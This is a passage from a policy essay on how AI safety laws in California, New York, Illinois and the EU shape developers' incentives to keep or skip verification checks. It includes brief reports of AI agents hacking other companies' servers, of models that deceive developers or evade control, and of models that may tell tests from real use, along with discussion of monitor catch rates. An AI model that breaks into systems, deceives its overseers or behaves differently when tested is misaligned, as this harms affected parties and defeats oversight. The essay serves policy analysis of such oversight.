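A law can bind developers that have promised nothing, and it can give outsiders access that no company can grant on a rival's behalf. It also changes what a developer gains by dropping a layer. Once there is a penalty, dropping the layer pays when

price of the layer + delay cost > developer's share of the loss × value of the layer + chance of getting caught × penalty

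Each legal device works mainly on one of these terms:

| Device | Term it changes | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Penalty, for breaking the plan | California, New York, Illinois |
| Required layer | Penalty, for skipping the layer | Illinois, European Union |
| Hold point | Delay cost, because skipping no longer speeds up the release | In none of these state laws |
| Licensed verifier | Value of the layer | California and Connecticut, both voluntary |
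| Liability | Developer's share of the loss | Ordinary lawsuits |
| Whistleblower protection | Chance of getting caught | California, Illinois |
| Equal waiting period | Delay cost, because rivals wait too | A California bill |

### Published safety plans

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or a model that evades control.

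The plan required by SB 53 has to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including its use of outside assessors and its reviews before release or extensive internal use. The law doesn't specify which layers a plan must contain, so a developer can lower its risk of violating the plan by committing to little. It can also rewrite the plan, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. A developer can therefore legally drop a layer, and the public may not learn of it until a month later.

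A developer that breaks its plan faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. In the earlier race example, a developer that bore a tenth of the loss gained about $1.08 million by skipping the middle layer, so the maximum penalty wouldn't quite deter it even if it were certain to be caught. For a model that brings in $50 million a week, $1 million is less than three and a half hours of sales. Several violations could add up to more, and a lawsuit would also hurt the company's reputation.

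Violations of SB 53 may well go undetected. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, but the law gives officials no power to inspect them.

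SB 53 also did not cover the first large incident, the hacking by OpenAI's agents, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, calls the omission a mistake. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but most of the definition requires death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. One other category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Agents that break into another company's servers without hurting anyone can easily fall outside the definition.

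*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, defends the law's light design. Rules written too early may lock in bad policy, but waiting too long may allow serious harm, so SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards and requires them to disclose evidence that later laws can use. The report calls the law a critical first step but concludes that California still needs stronger independent evaluation, better information on serious incidents, and a response to AI that could fully automate AI research. Independent evaluation and incident information were still the law's weak points a year after it passed.

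New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March 2026 brought the Act close to California's law and gave New York's financial regulator broad power to make and enforce rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that large developers will share the cost of the office that does this. The levy funds the regulator rather than verifiers, but it gives New York a budget for detecting when developers don't follow their frameworks.

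### Required layers and hold points

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outside check. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, every large developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance, and must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

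| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with plans and audits from 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

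Audit requirements were hard to pass into law elsewhere, and legislators removed them from two bills. New York's bill originally required audits, and an earlier version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

In a Senate amendment to the Illinois bill, legislators tried to keep the auditor independent. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents, although the developer may require the auditor to read them at the developer's offices and may restrict note-taking. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and a similar arrangement made car inspectors lenient in Chile.

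*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the audit also tests companies against their own standards. A developer with a weak plan can pass by following it. The audit is yearly, and no release has to wait for it, so a developer that releases a model every two months could release five between audits.

A hold point is a step at which work must stop until a named outside party has signed off. A developer that skips the check can't release any sooner, so avoiding delay is no longer a reason to skip it. In the race example, delay made up $1 million of the middle layer's $1.15 million cost, so only the $150,000 price would still give a developer a reason to avoid the check.

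The pressure then moves to the verifier, since the developer loses money every day until the verifier signs. Verifiers can also be too cautious. An official who approves a dangerous model will be blamed, while few people will notice the benefits lost when a safe model comes out three months late, so the official has a reason to keep asking for more tests.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would instead let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. Releases would go ahead unless the Secretary acted. This avoids needless waiting, but the Secretary can act only on dangers that somebody has already found, so the power depends on other layers to find them.

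The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closer to requiring outside checks for each model. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test any model that could pose large-scale risks, in addition to running its own tests. It is exempt from outside testing if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, a suitable model that has already gone through the code's process. It is also exempt if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find qualified evaluators. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

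The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could trigger it by offering poor pay and only three days of access. But the EU's penalties are much heavier than California's. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models that break its rules. For a company with $20 billion in sales, that is $600 million. A 1 in 500 chance of the full fine would then be an expected loss of $1.2 million, which is more than the $1.08 million gained by skipping the middle layer.

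The EU's scientific panel gives the Commission another way to learn when to investigate. The panel can issue alerts, and a third of its 60 members can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, as The Next Web reports. At least 80 percent of the members must come from the EU and a few associated European countries, which protects the panel's independence from American companies but excludes many of the people who know those companies' models best.

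### Licensed verifiers

An independent verification organisation is a private body that a government licenses or approves to assess AI developers. Licensing is meant to raise the value of a layer by keeping out incompetent or captured verifiers. So far, the state schemes do not require developers to use these organisations.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026, as the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The Next Web reported that the bill passed the legislature at the end of August. An AI Frontiers essay, however, stated that the bill had failed. The essay described a different version, under which a developer that met a private verifier's standards would have been protected from lawsuits over harm.

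The signed law has no such shield and doesn't require anyone to hire a verifier. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must set criteria for approving verification organisations and procedures for suspending them. These organisations may charge the companies they assess market rates, but payment can't depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a completed audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

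That gives developers only a modest reason to buy an audit. Suppose one model in 1,000 leads to a $1 billion lawsuit, and an audit cuts the developer's chance of losing from 50 to 40 percent. The audit is then worth $100,000 per model in court, less than the $150,000 the middle layer costs. A complete shield from liability would be worth $500,000, but it would also remove most of the developer's reason to care whether the audit was good. California's compromise makes the audit less attractive than a complete shield would, but it keeps the developer answerable for the audit's quality.

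A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry and bars unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia's legislature has asked a state commission to recommend a licensing scheme. Connecticut has started a multi-year pilot in which its consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers, which is enough for developers to shop around for a lenient one. Certification by one of these verifiers would help a company in court without fully protecting it.

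The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to use licensed verifiers. The verifiers would assess whether a developer's plan adequately reduces catastrophic risk, which is harder than checking whether the developer followed it. The bill was still before House committees in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would also override state laws that impose new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo audits or report incidents.

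If Congress passed the bill in this form, the largest developers could face a better audit than Illinois requires, and other developers might face none. Illinois will accept a federal standard in place of its own only if the federal audits are at least as rigorous, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But Congress doesn't need the state's agreement to override its law. Federal agencies may also challenge the state laws without a new statute. In December 2025, President Trump ordered them to contest state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

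### Liability and firms that can't pay

Liability raises the developer's share of the loss. A government doesn't have to know which layers are useful, because a developer that must pay for the harm has a reason to find out. The economist Steven Shavell described the main limit of liability in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm can't lose more than it owns, so when the harm it might cause exceeds its assets, it takes too little care and takes on too many risky activities.

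If a defective model would do $20 billion of damage, the middle layer is worth $14.4 million to society, because it prevents a bad release in 0.072 percent of cases. A developer with $500 million in assets values it at $360,000, a fortieth as much. That covers the layer's $150,000 price but not its $1.15 million cost in a race.

Whether a developer keeps a layer can also depend on the legal standard. The examples so far have assumed strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In the example of the $1 billion defect, if courts treat skipping the middle layer as negligent, a developer that keeps the layer owes nothing when something goes wrong. One that skips it pays for every bad release that the other two layers miss, at an average cost of $1.2 million. That is slightly more than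 the $1.15 million cost of the check, so a developer with enough assets keeps the layer even in a race, which it would not do under strict liability.

This advantage disappears if victims must prove that the skipped check would have caught the fault. The middle layer would have caught only 60 percent of those faults, which brings the average cost back down to $720,000. A negligence rule also requires a court to decide which layers a reasonable developer would have used, with little settled practice to guide it.

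*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California legislators gave up liability provisions while negotiating SB 53. The law leaves existing rights to sue in place, but neither it nor the Illinois act gives victims a new one. Shavell's problem is a good reason to combine liability with required layers, because a firm that can't pay for a disaster can still carry out a check.

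The state laws require the fewest layers from frontier developers with few sales, where a requirement would be most useful. A start-up that trains a frontier model with investors' money and has few sales is the kind of firm that liability deters least. Under SB 53, it would have to publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety plan, and the law's penalties for violations apply only to large developers. The legislature acknowledged in the text that smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further laws.

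### Protecting people who report a skipped check

Whistleblower protection raises the chance that a developer who skips a layer gets caught. Suppose ten employees know that their company skipped one, and each has a 1 percent chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one of them does is about 10 percent. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 5 percent, the combined chance rises to 40 percent. With a $3 million penalty, the expected cost of skipping rises from roughly $290,000 to $1.2 million, which exceeds the $1.08 million gain. The protection costs the developer almost nothing and delays no release.

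SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter. Because breaking a published plan violates the law, an employee can report a developer for skipping any layer its plan promised.

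The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who happens to notice a skipped test may not qualify. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments limited who was eligible.

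This part of SB 53 also protects employees only if they report to the attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate the problem. An employee who told an outside assessor such as METR about a skipped layer could not rely on it, although assessors depend on frank conversations with staff. New York's final act has no whistleblower protection, as MultiState notes.

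### Making every developer wait

A waiting period requires every developer to wait a fixed time before releasing or otherwise using a new model. It removes the part of the delay cost that comes from losing business to rivals. In the race example, this cut the cost of a week's delay from $1 million to $200,000.

A check that fits inside a compulsory wait adds no delay. If every developer must wait 60 days, a one-week check costs only its $150,000 price. A developer will then keep the middle layer if it bears at least 21 percent of the loss. That threshold is about 49 percent if the check itself causes the delay that all developers share. A compulsory wait helps slow human checks most, because they no longer have to compete with automated ones on speed.

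The 60-day wait costs society about $1.7 million, at $200,000 a week in business that nobody gets. That is more than the $720,000 in losses that the middle layer prevents, but much less than the $19.5 million that all three layers prevent together. A long wait is therefore worthwhile only if developers use it for several checks or if the possible damage is very large. The wait alone doesn't make developers check anything, so a law would need to combine it with required layers.

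California may be the first state to try something similar. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports a bill to set "speed limits" on AI development. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), from Sen. Scott Wiener's office, says that in September 2026 the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the leading companies to agree on an independently verified pace. A law would be firmer than a pact because a company could not withdraw when a rival got ahead.

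The effect of a waiting period would depend heavily on which event starts it. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to others, so a waiting period based on that definition would not slow internal use. Developers could still use each new model to build the next one, and could still run internal tests like those that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A rule that covered internal use would be much harder to enforce, because outsiders can't see when that use begins. Developers might also present a new model as a series of small updates, each too minor to trigger the wait.

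### Requiring a layer or a result

All these devices can require either a layer of verification or a result. A law can require a developer to have its model tested, or it can forbid the release of a model that is too dangerous. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 took the second approach and would have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The final act relies on plans and reports instead.

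Layers are easier to verify. Anyone can see whether an audit report exists, and a court can decide whether a developer ran the tests it promised. But people can satisfy a rule that requires layers without doing the useful part of the check, as the nurses who double-checked medicines together and the Boeing inspector who signed off without looking at the aircraft did.

A law that requires a result lets the developer find the cheapest way to achieve it, and a token check won't help the developer if the model still fails. But the result is hard to measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

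Testing can measure frequent behaviour. If a model never tries to break into another system in 30,000 test runs, statisticians can be about 95 percent confident that its true rate under those conditions is below 1 in 10,000. That figure is weak evidence about real use if the model can distinguish the tests from it. No feasible number of runs would be enough to assess the risk of a disaster that might happen once in a model's lifetime.

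A law could instead require a layer to achieve a measured result. Regulators could plant 100 known faults in a developer's records and require its monitors to find at least 80. A monitor that found exactly 80 would probably have a true catch rate between 71 and 87 percent, which is precise enough to expose a token check. Developers might train their monitors to recognise planted faults, so the regulator would have to keep changing them. The test also can't show how well a layer finds kinds of faults nobody has thought of. Even so, measuring a catch rate is much easier than determining whether the model is safe.

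### Cost, ageing rules and moving away

Opponents of these laws worry most about small firms, because a check costs about the same whatever the company's size. A $2 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in sales 0.4 percent of its revenue, but a company with $20 billion only 0.01 percent. Past regulation gives this worry some support. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, cites an estimate that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared because of the EU's data protection law.

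The three states' revenue threshold largely addresses this objection, but it also gives lighter duties to the start-ups that liability deters least. The computing threshold protects small firms less over time. O'Keefe and Frazier note that 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023, and the price falls as chips improve. Newer models also gain ability by working longer on each question, so a model trained below the threshold may be more dangerous than one would expect from the computing used to train it.

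AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours starting with compulsory disclosure, because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. Developers can update a published plan as quickly as their models change, but they can also remove a verification layer from it. A better compromise is for the legislature to require an outside check and let a regulator update the methods. New York's regulator can make such rules. In California, a state department will recommend new definitions each year, but they take effect only if the legislature acts.

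The trade association CCIA argues that measures like those in California and New York will push innovation elsewhere. Moving a headquarters out of Illinois would achieve little, because the amended bill covers developers that build, deploy or operate models in the state. To avoid the law, a company would also have to give up its customers there. OpenAI has endorsed the states' common approach as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, and a company planning to leave would have little reason to do that.

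The objection is stronger for whole countries and for expensive devices. Publishing a plan won't decide whether American or Chinese developers lead, but a 90-day wait that only Americans observe might matter. A government can apply the wait to foreign models sold in its market, but it can't easily stop a foreign developer from using its own model in research during those 90 days.

### Rules that start once compliance is cheap

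O'Keefe and Frazier think AI will weaken the objection that complying with AI rules costs too much. They say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate over regulating AI, but they agree that future AI systems will do much of the work these rules require. Those systems could test other models for weaknesses, monitor for incidents and write transparency reports. If so, a rule that would ruin a small firm today might be affordable in a few years.

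They propose "automatability triggers", under which a legislature passes a rule now but the rule takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. Their example is a ban on the unauthorised export of models that would greatly help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. The ban would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test could identify such models. The test would have to cost no more than $10,000 per model, be available to every firm on fair terms, and have false positive and false negative rates of at most 1 percent. Companies would know in advance that a market for such a test was coming.

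The accuracy requirement could delay the rule for a long time. To be 95 percent confident that a test misses no more than 1 percent of dangerous models, an evaluator would have to try it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and catch all of them, and it would be undesirable for that many to exist. The Secretary could accept weaker evidence, but a Secretary who disliked the rule could wait indefinitely for better proof.

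False alarms would be easier to handle. If 5 of 1,000 models were dangerous, a test that met the limits might flag all 5 along with about 10 harmless ones, and experts could review that many by hand.

O'Keefe and Frazier accept that a trigger can bring a rule into force too late if dangerous abilities arrive before the tools for checking them. They also warn that someone could use an automated test for dangerous models to train one. Some costs won't fall at all, because AI can't shorten a waiting period fixed by law and some tests need people by design.

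Triggers therefore suit automated tests and reporting better than the layers that developers have most reason to skip. In a race, most of the cost of the middle layer is delay, so a fully liable developer would drop a week-long check even if AI made it free to run. If AI also cut the week to a day, the cost of the delay would fall to about $143,000 and the developer would keep the layer. A trigger for the middle layers would have to measure how long a check takes as well as its price.
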